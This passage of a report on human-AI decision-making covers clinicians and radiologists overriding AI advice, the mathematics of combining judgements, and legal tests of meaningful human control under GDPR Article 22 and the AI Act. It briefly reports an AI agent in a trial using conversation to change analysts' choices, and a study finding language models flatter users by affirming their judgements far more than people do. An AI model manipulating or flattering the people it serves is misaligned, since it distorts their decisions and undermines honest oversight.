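If people sometimes reject answers that they and the machine share, 001 − 110 has to be added to both differences, because each rejection gains a right answer when both were wrong and loses one when both were right.

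A service can do this accounting only if it records the person's answer before showing the advice and later learns which answer was right. It cannot learn that for a transfer that never took place.

### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven sets of clinical decisions. In each, clinicians answered first, then saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision. Five sets used simulated AI, and the other two, from studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, used real systems.

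| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Correct overrides | Harmful overrides | Right answers given up for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | 21 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | 12 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | 75 |
| Lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | 61 |
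| Fractures on spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | 5 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | 141 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | 540 |

Clinicians were more accurate with the AI's help than without it in all seven comparisons. With its help, they also beat the AI in the three where it was less accurate than the clinicians alone, but not in the four where it was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that when a machine is much better than its users, they come to rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

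The counts fit the pattern but not this explanation. In the four failures, clinicians gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 169 times but overrode correct advice 1,339 times, so most of the loss came from relying on the AI too little. Clinicians kept their own answer in about 74% of their disagreements with the AI.

The bleeding study shows how this happens among competent people. Clinicians kept their answer 85% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 63% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. They could tell the difference to some extent, but the cases where the AI was right were twice as common, so they overrode correct advice more often than wrong advice.

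The right remedy depends on the explanation. Campagner and colleagues recommend slowing users down, for instance by having them give their own judgement before seeing the advice. But the clinicians in all seven studies already did this, and it may have made some of them more attached to their first answer. Seven studies are also too few to establish a general rule, and in the small-bowel study the pair fell short of the AI by only 21 decisions in 4,480.

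### Why no general formula guarantees a gain

A service can try to avoid bad overrides by combining the person's and the machine's answers with a fixed formula, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this cannot guarantee a gain, even when both answers come with accurate estimates of their uncertainty.

In the model, the person and the machine each give a probability that the answer is yes. Both are calibrated, meaning that among all the cases where one of them gives 70%, the answer is yes 70% of the time. A combining rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. The rule is called reliable if it is never less accurate than the less accurate party, which is a weak requirement. The theorem is that every reliable rule in effect always follows the same party, except that it may switch when the other is completely certain.

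An invented set of 150 cases shows what goes wrong with averaging.

| Person's estimate | Machine's estimate | Cases | Right answer | Answer from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 30 | No | Yes |
| 40% | 70% | 30 | No | Yes |
| 70% | 70% | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 40% | 20 | Yes | No |

The person puts the chance of yes at 70% in 100 cases, and the answer is yes in 70 of them. In the other 50 cases the person puts it at 40%, and the answer is yes in 20. The person is therefore calibrated, and so is the machine. Each gets 100 of the 150 cases right alone, but averaging their estimates gets only 70 right. Following whichever is more confident also gets 70 right.

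Calibration describes the person's and the machine's probabilities separately, so neither set shows how the outcome depends on both together. The person's 70% is accurate across all 100 cases, but in the 30 where the machine's probability is 40%, the answer is always no.

This example is contrived, and the theorem rules out only a guarantee based on calibration alone. It does not imply that averaging usually fails. Peng and colleagues point to methods that work because they rely on more than calibration. Majority votes do well when the voters' errors are independent, but a service cannot assume this of a person and a machine that read the same notes. Other methods learn from past cases which side tends to be right when the two disagree. The bed service could build a record of such cases wherever it learns the outcome.

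The exception for certainty also suggests a modest role for the officer. She could follow the program unless she knows it is wrong, for instance because it proposed a bed on a ward that closed this afternoon.

### Radiologists with and without AI

Radiologists and AI seem well placed to do better together than either would alone, since radiologists usually know a patient's history and image-reading AI often does not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the readings against the pooled opinion of five specialists.

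The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of its probabilities and theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their estimates towards the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The probabilities helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

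More information should not make a perfectly rational radiologist worse, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that would explain it. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where 1 would be correct for both. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of one to four, and the AI adds independent evidence that should multiply those odds by four. Her estimate should rise to 50%, but with these weights it would rise only to about 30%.

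The harm came from double counting, since underweighting alone would only have reduced the benefit. The radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A faint shadow that worries a radiologist will often raise the AI's probability too, and she then counts the shadow twice. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

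The researchers then calculated who should read which X-rays, given these mistakes. The AI would read some alone, radiologists would read most of the others without seeing its output, and few would go to a radiologist using the AI. The researchers note that training might correct the mistakes and change this result, and that the result may not apply to generative AI.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) re-analysed the same 227 radiologists using a different measure of accuracy, the share of yes-or-no findings that agreed with the specialists. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy improved more with AI. This is a correlation, but it makes sense because people who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to the AI.

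Hospital records cover far more decisions, but it is harder to tell from them who was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking.

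When the radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those overrides were probably mistakes. But treatment could have cleared a real clot by then, and doctors choose which patients to scan again, so the 54% is not the rate of harmful overrides.

### What hundreds of experiments found

Outside medicine, too, a person and a machine together seldom do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers published up to October 2026 on people working with generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results. In 2024, the same researchers had pooled 370 results by hand, mostly from studies of older kinds of AI.

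| Comparison | 2024 result (g) | October 2026 result (g) | 95% confidence interval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score about 5.3 points more than people alone, but 3.5 points less than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. Researchers can use g to pool experiments that measured different things, such as speed and accuracy, though a gain in one may matter much more than the same gain in the other.

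The two results for 2026 come from different sets of experiments. The comparison with people alone uses 1,955 effect sizes. The comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, uses only 171, from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself. Most researchers therefore did not collect the data that could show whether their participants should have left the task to the AI.

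In these experiments, AI improved people's performance more when it was stronger than they were, and its lead was concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision rather than creating something. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone. Results were better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these links as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

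The averages also combine very different experiments, so they poorly predict results in any one workplace. Small experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. The negative result looks more robust. It shrank to −0.20 when the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, but did not disappear. The researchers checked the AI agents on only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI system checked the figures from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

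Comparing a person and machine together with whichever of the two does better alone is also a demanding test, because the researchers identified the better one after seeing both scores, whereas an organisation has to guess beforehand.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that many experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 result and found that only ten gave participants the right answers as they went along. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases.

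In one meta-analysis, people who received a machine's explanations but not the right answers did worse than the better of person or machine alone (g = −0.31), while people who received both tended to do better (g = +0.30). A person who sees how each case turned out can learn which explanations to believe. The evidence is thin, however, since only 24 effect sizes involved both explanations and feedback, and no study had assigned feedback at random.

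### Conversation and one-way advice

In all seven of the clinical studies, people could accept or reject the machine's answer. In a conversation, they can also question it, supply something it has missed, and arrive at an answer that neither had at the start. Conversation could therefore produce more cases of reliance pattern 001. If it led the officer to the right answer for 25 of the 40 patients about whom both were wrong, and caused no new errors elsewhere, the pair's score would rise from 880 to 905. That would beat the program's score even if her overrides did not improve.

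Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found signs that a person and a machine can do better together than either does alone in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39%.

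Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and talking to Llama raised it by 16. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they measure augmentation because they compare the pair with the person alone. The pairs also showed complementarity, since people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and people working with Llama, the weaker model, did better than people alone.

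People improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. On questions that the person and the model would each probably have gotten wrong alone, the pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by following whichever of the two was more accurate.

The researchers then applied the same analysis to Gagan Bansal's experiments with one-way advice, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. On average, these pairs also beat both people alone and the AI alone, but for a different reason. They gained where the AI was right and did worse than people alone on every question it got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always picking the right side. On law-school questions, their lead over the better side might not hold with a different set of questions.

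This is good evidence that the average score can hide two different processes, but weaker evidence that conversation caused the difference. The two datasets came from separate experiments with different people, tasks and AI systems, and nobody assigned participants at random to conversation or one-way advice. Both language models are also far behind those of late 2026.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. People whose messages took account of the information the model had or needed got better answers with its help, but did no better alone. Woods had seen something similar with human advisers in the 1980s, when the successful sessions were those in which both sides helped define the problem. Conversation also carries a risk, because the agent in the Greenfields trial used it to change the analysts' choices.

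### Dividing the cases

A person and a machine can also do better together than either alone without advising each other, if each takes the cases it handles better. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). They first asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true, showing them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. The people got 73.5% right, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI.

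When the AI gave a statement a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have been more accurate if they had followed it. At 50%, the AI's answer was no better than a guess, but people were right 62% of the time. The researchers therefore had the AI decide the statements it was confident about and sent the rest to people, which they predicted would raise accuracy to 75.1%.

A second experiment with new participants broadly confirmed the predictions. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements made almost no difference. As with the radiologists, nearly all the benefit came from deciding who should handle each case rather than from the advice.

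The benefit also depends on how good the AI is. The researchers used their results to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving them all to the AI. On a task like this one, giving a person the last word would then need a justification other than accuracy.

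## What counts as human control in ethics and in law

Even if a machine decides about as accurately without a person, there may still be reason to involve one, because somebody ought to control what the machine does and because the law may require it. Both reasons depend on what counts as control. Philosophers and judges have proposed tests for this, and a useful case to try them on is a duty officer at the bed desk who approves each transfer in ten seconds.

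### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control, long used in the debate on autonomous weapons, describe where a person stands in relation to a "loop". In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch described weapons that fire only on a human command (in the loop), weapons that a human can override (on the loop) and weapons that need no human input (out of the loop).

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal role in the decision. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process runs without them but they can stop or change it. By the same logic, people are out of the loop when the process runs without them and nobody can change the result before it takes effect.

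| Term | What happens if the person does nothing | Example at the bed desk |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Nothing | No ambulance leaves until the officer approves |
| On the loop | The machine's choice goes ahead, although the person could have stopped it | The ambulance leaves after five minutes unless the officer objects |
| Out of the loop | The machine's choice goes ahead, and nobody could have stopped it | The filter removes patient E before anyone sees the request |

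The terms apply to single decisions, not whole systems. The officer is in the loop for patient B's transfer and out of it for patient E's rejection, on the same night and with the same program. For Baum and Laux, people are also on the loop if they correct the process more slowly, by reviewing its results or by setting limits in advance and revising them. The analyst who chose the ten-point cutoff would qualify only if they later check whom it removes and can change it.

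None of this describes how much power a person has. No transfer can happen without the officer's approval, but if she would approve any list, she has no influence over who gets a bed. A colleague who is only on the loop has more real authority if she has time to read the notes and her manager supports her when she stops a transfer. Baum and Laux accept this and say that someone who clicks "approve" without judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing anything.

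A person's position also does not show whether they judge independently. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who oversees an early-warning system and has worked with it so long that its predictions have shaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override the system, but will probably miss some of the patients it misses.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the metaphor of a human "in the loop". In a robot, a control loop is a real path that carries sensor readings to a controller and commands back. At work, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed. A company can therefore say that a human is in the loop and let customers assume that this person has control, when the person only receives information. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They would instead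 ask who is involved, what these people can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect.

Baum and Laux's definitions withstand much of this criticism because "gate" and "switch" at least specify what happens when nobody responds. The ten-second officer would have trouble answering Wilson and colleagues' last question.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

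*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the term was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats broadly agree that such control is desirable but have never agreed on a definition.

Critics of autonomous weapons mainly objected that machines could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants, that it was wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible after an unlawful killing. Campaigners against these weapons held that humans must remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them.

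They added "meaningful" because presence is too weak a requirement. A person can be present at a launch and only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. But there was little agreement on what more to require. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, wanted a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thought it could be enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures before they release the weapon, even if nobody is involved afterwards.

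In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) thought that settling what counts as human control required a theory of control, which they took from the philosophy of moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help and recognise the reason to go out, yet be unable to. The process behind this inaction does not respond to reasons, so we excuse it. A process can also respond to reasons without being the person's own, for example when someone has brainwashed them.

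Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. From this they derive two conditions, and a system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

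### The ten-second officer

Good results do not prove that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A test for tracking has to consider what the system would do if the relevant facts were different.

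Suppose the board's reason for having the bed program is to save as many patients as possible. On the original night, the best plan, which gave D a bed, would have gained four points more than the program's plan. If D's gain had been 34 points instead of 24, the best plan would have gained 14 points more. The program would still have proposed the same two transfers, because D would still have been second on its list, behind B at 35. As D's gain rises from 24 to 34, the program does not respond to the growing reason to move D.

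The condition applies to the person and the machine together, so a good officer could make up for the program's failure if she had enough time. Ten seconds is too short for that, so the officer and the program do not meet the condition.

The ten seconds are only part of the cause, however. The relevant reasons can come from designers, legislators or policymakers rather than the operator. If the service had a program that compared whole plans and reliably responded to the board's reasons, the desk could pass the tracking test even if the officer contributed nothing.

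The tracing condition fails for another reason. It requires one person to understand both how the program works and their own responsibility for the transfers, and here no one does. The analyst knows that the program places patients one at a time and removes small gains, but assumes that the officer answers for the transfers. The officer knows that she will answer for them, but does not know how the program places patients or that it removed E. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate what it can do.

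Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving. If the officer has ten seconds per transfer because a manager gave her the work of three people, the manager is partly responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. An officer who starts a shift knowing that she can't read the notes therefore has some responsibility too.

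The service could fix both failures by having the program compare whole plans and by appointing a senior doctor who understands the program and accepts responsibility for its results. The officer could still approve transfers in ten seconds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that "meaningful human control" doesn't guarantee a careful person at the moment of decision. On their account, as on Roorda's, a person can control an outcome from a distance and well in advance, although they doubt that current military procedures are enough.

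Their account also leaves large questions open, including whose reasons count. If the ward doctors think the most urgent patient should go first and the board prefers the largest gain, the program cannot track both. The account also sets no threshold for how responsive a system must be. Control does not make a system good, either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have it under meaningful human control, which is why the commander is guilty.

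### When a score is a decision

A court cannot leave the threshold open, because it has to decide whether a particular person was wronged. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when three conditions are met:

1. There is a decision.
2. It is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as health or reliability).
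3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Such decisions are prohibited unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to using sensitive data, including health data.

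The second condition appears easy to avoid, because a decision is arguably not "solely" automated if a person signs it at the end. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about a similar workaround.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

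In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be the decision when a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The score therefore had a "determining role", and no person had taken part in calculating it.

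The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. She could ask the bank, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU left the German court to determine whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

The ruling places decision authority close to where organisation theorists would locate real authority. But it rests on weaker evidence than a counterfactual test would provide, since the banks might have rejected many of the same people without the score. The CJEU accepted the German court's findings and did not set a percentage at which a bank begins to "draw strongly" on a score.

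At the bed desk, Article 22 fits the rejection of patient E best. The filter removed E without human involvement, and losing a chance of intensive care is surely a significant effect. The officer's approvals are harder to classify. If an outside company calculated the survival estimates and sent them to the service, the case would resemble SCHUFA. If the service runs the program itself, no separate company is involved, and a court would have to examine how substantial the officer's review is.

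### Symbolic review at Uber

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined such a review eight months before the SCHUFA ruling. Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software applying dozens of rules first flagged the drivers, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal rules required them to consider facts besides the software's output.

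Humans were in the loop on paper, and the lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the reviews had not been shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the Kraków-based risk team had spoken to before deciding whether to close an account permanently.

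The court held that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated and broke Article 22. The fourth driver had a personal interview before Uber closed the account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

Uber could describe a procedure in all four drivers' cases, but it persuaded the judges only in the fourth, where it could point to something a person had done that the software could not do. Even so, an interview does not prove that the interviewer was willing to change the outcome. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that under European guidelines, the person who intervenes must also have the authority and competence to change the decision.

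A bed service in the same position would need records of what its officers did, such as calls to wards, requests for further tests and proposals they changed. An officer who spends ten seconds on each approval leaves hardly any such records. A quota of overrides would produce evidence of activity, but it could easily make the decisions worse.

The court also ordered Uber to give the three drivers information about how it had reached its decisions, and rejected Uber's defence that all of this information was a trade secret. Uber was slow to comply, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling against the company that October.

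Metikoš objected that the court had limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. An algorithm can also be crucial when a person makes the final decision, and the people affected need an explanation then too. The SCHUFA ruling has since narrowed this gap, as has Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person makes them.

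### The British test, and the future of Article 22

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

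This puts into statute roughly how the Amsterdam judges had interpreted the word "solely". The bed program's survival estimates are a form of profiling, so the more they determine the choice, the harder it should be for a service to argue that the officer's involvement is meaningful. But the Act sets no minimum review time or rate of disagreement, and ten seconds might be enough for an obvious case.

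The Act also relaxed the rule. British organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided that they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. So although the test of human involvement is now clearer, it matters less for many decisions. The tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so they would still cover the bed desk.

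In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and is separate from the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. Baum and Laux (2026) still analyse Article 22 as a prohibition.

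### What the AI Act asks of designers and overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs the design of high-risk AI systems, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR governs decisions about individuals. Companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The developer must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the user organisation to put in place. These measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

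The bed program would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could require at the bed desk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The officer knows that the program places patients one at a time and replaces missing measurements with averages |
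| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | She sees how often she has approved planted errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows that each estimate could be off by fifteen points |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | She can swap B and D without having to cancel an ambulance first |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | A stop button also halts transfers that the program has already set in motion |

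Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who these people should be. She describes companies that dismissed senior staff and then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. Such contractors would have the competence, but they might not have the authority.

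According to Leiden University (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink analyses Article 14 in terms of the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and their working environment. The ten-second officer has the authority, since she may refuse any transfer. But she understands little about the program, and her working environment leaves her no time to use what she knows.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 can protect people better than Article 22. A company can keep a decision from being "solely" automated by adding a human approval step, however routine, whereas Article 14 requires a way to stop the system and someone prepared to use it. (The Uber ruling suggests that judges will not accept every approval step.) In their terms, approving transfers and overseeing the program are two roles, even if the officer holds both. Someone who must keep transfers moving is badly placed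 to question the program that proposes them. They suggest adding a more independent person at another level. This could be a doctor who reviews a week's approvals and removed requests together, and who would be the first person at the service to see patient E's file.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as triage and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys. Until then, no court can rule on what "effectively" means in practice.

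### Green's case against oversight policies

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that the EU also expects oversight to build trust in AI, and raises the question of whether that trust would be warranted. Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, had already argued that such trust would often be unwarranted. He surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and some required human input to be "meaningful".

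Green found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests they cannot do so in the way the policies expect. He also found that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms as a result. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to fix or reject, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. Wilson and colleagues, who largely agree with Green, quote his conclusion that such policies "create a loophole" through which agencies can also escape accountability for the harm.

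Suppose the supplier admits that the bed program's estimates are poor for patients with missing measurements. The board would probably refuse to install the program without an officer to oversee it, but if an officer must approve each transfer, the board can tell itself that she will notice the bad estimates, even though her screen does not mark them. If a patient then dies, the board can hold her responsible because she signed the approval.

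Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

His first claim is too broad. In three of the seven sets of clinical decisions that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors corrected the AI more often than they wrongly overrode it. Whether people can oversee a machine depends on the people, the machine and the task. But this strengthens the case for his remedy, since an agency can only find out whether its own arrangement works by testing it.

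The second claim is plausible but harder to establish. A survey of policies can show that they permit flawed algorithms, but showing that the policies cause agencies to adopt such algorithms requires knowing what the agencies would have done otherwise. Some might have installed the same tools with no human review.

### Replies to Green

One reply is that Green's evidence counts against bad oversight rather than all oversight. Baum and Laux would agree that a person who approves everything is no safeguard, and would propose prepared overseers at several levels of an organisation. They admit that oversight could become harder if people no longer approve each decision but instead stop the system when it malfunctions, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Their proposal ends up close to Green's, since both rely on the institution more than on the individual overseer. The main difference is that Green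 wants the evidence before an agency adopts the algorithm, while Baum and Laux are mostly concerned with what happens once it is running. A service would need both advance evidence and continuing oversight, because no test in advance will reveal every malfunction.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is unreliable but argues that its quality depends more on relationships among people than on the relationship between the machine and its designated human, which is the focus of most research and of the AI Act. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that professionals' expertise, in fields from radiology to policing, develops through their dealings with others and is not simply an individual attribute.

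Banks considers three kinds of relationship. The first is among the professionals who use the system. A confident score or a fluent answer may discourage them from asking a colleague, and the habit of consulting can fade. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. Someone used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take.

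The second is between users and developers. Developers need to see how the work is done, and users can help correct data and adapt the system to their profession's values. If an officer at the bed desk talked to the analyst, the officer would learn about the cutoff, and the analyst would learn that nobody reviews the requests it removes. Together they would have the two kinds of understanding that the tracing condition requires, and either could explain to the other the kind they lacked.

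The third is between users and the people their decisions affect. Somebody had talked to only one of the four Uber drivers, and that driver's case was the only one that involved a real human intervention. At the bed desk, the program could notify the ward doctor when it removes a request. Patient E's doctor could then telephone the officer, who would hear of E for the first time.

Banks offers a theory but does not test it. The experiments on conversation and Woods's study of human advisers give it some support, but neither measured whether better relationships among staff lead to fewer harmful decisions. Green's worry about legitimacy also remains, because a board could cite regular meetings between officers and developers to justify installing a poor program, just as it could cite the officer's signature. The bed service could check the theory by counting how many removed requests the ward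 doctors challenge and how many of those patients then get a bed, and by timing how long an officer with nine calls waiting takes to answer the telephone.

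## Should a person always have the last word?

Better oversight would help the duty officer, but it doesn't settle whether her choice should prevail whenever she and the program disagree. The three main arguments for always giving a person the last word are that somebody has to answer for the decision, that people catch mistakes machines cannot detect, and that the people it affects deserve a hearing.

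### Somebody has to answer for the decision

The argument from answerability has four premises, and if all of them hold, a person should have the last word.

1. Somebody must answer for a decision that does serious harm.
2. It is fair to make people answer only for what they controlled.
3. A machine cannot answer for anything.
4. Having the last word gives a person control.

Sometimes nobody is to blame for a loss, which casts doubt on whether somebody must always answer for one. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle across Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive and a sandstorm hides the ground, so nobody is to blame when the vehicle falls into a hole. Society absorbs the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. A bed service could likewise compensate families after a bad transfer. But patient D's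 family could want an explanation even if nobody was at fault, and money would not provide one. Matthias counts the ability to explain one's intentions and beliefs as one meaning of responsibility.

Responsibility for an ordinary machine goes with control of it. Matthias argues that the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. This is harder to apply to a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias's example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody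 had enough control over what the machine did to take responsibility for it.

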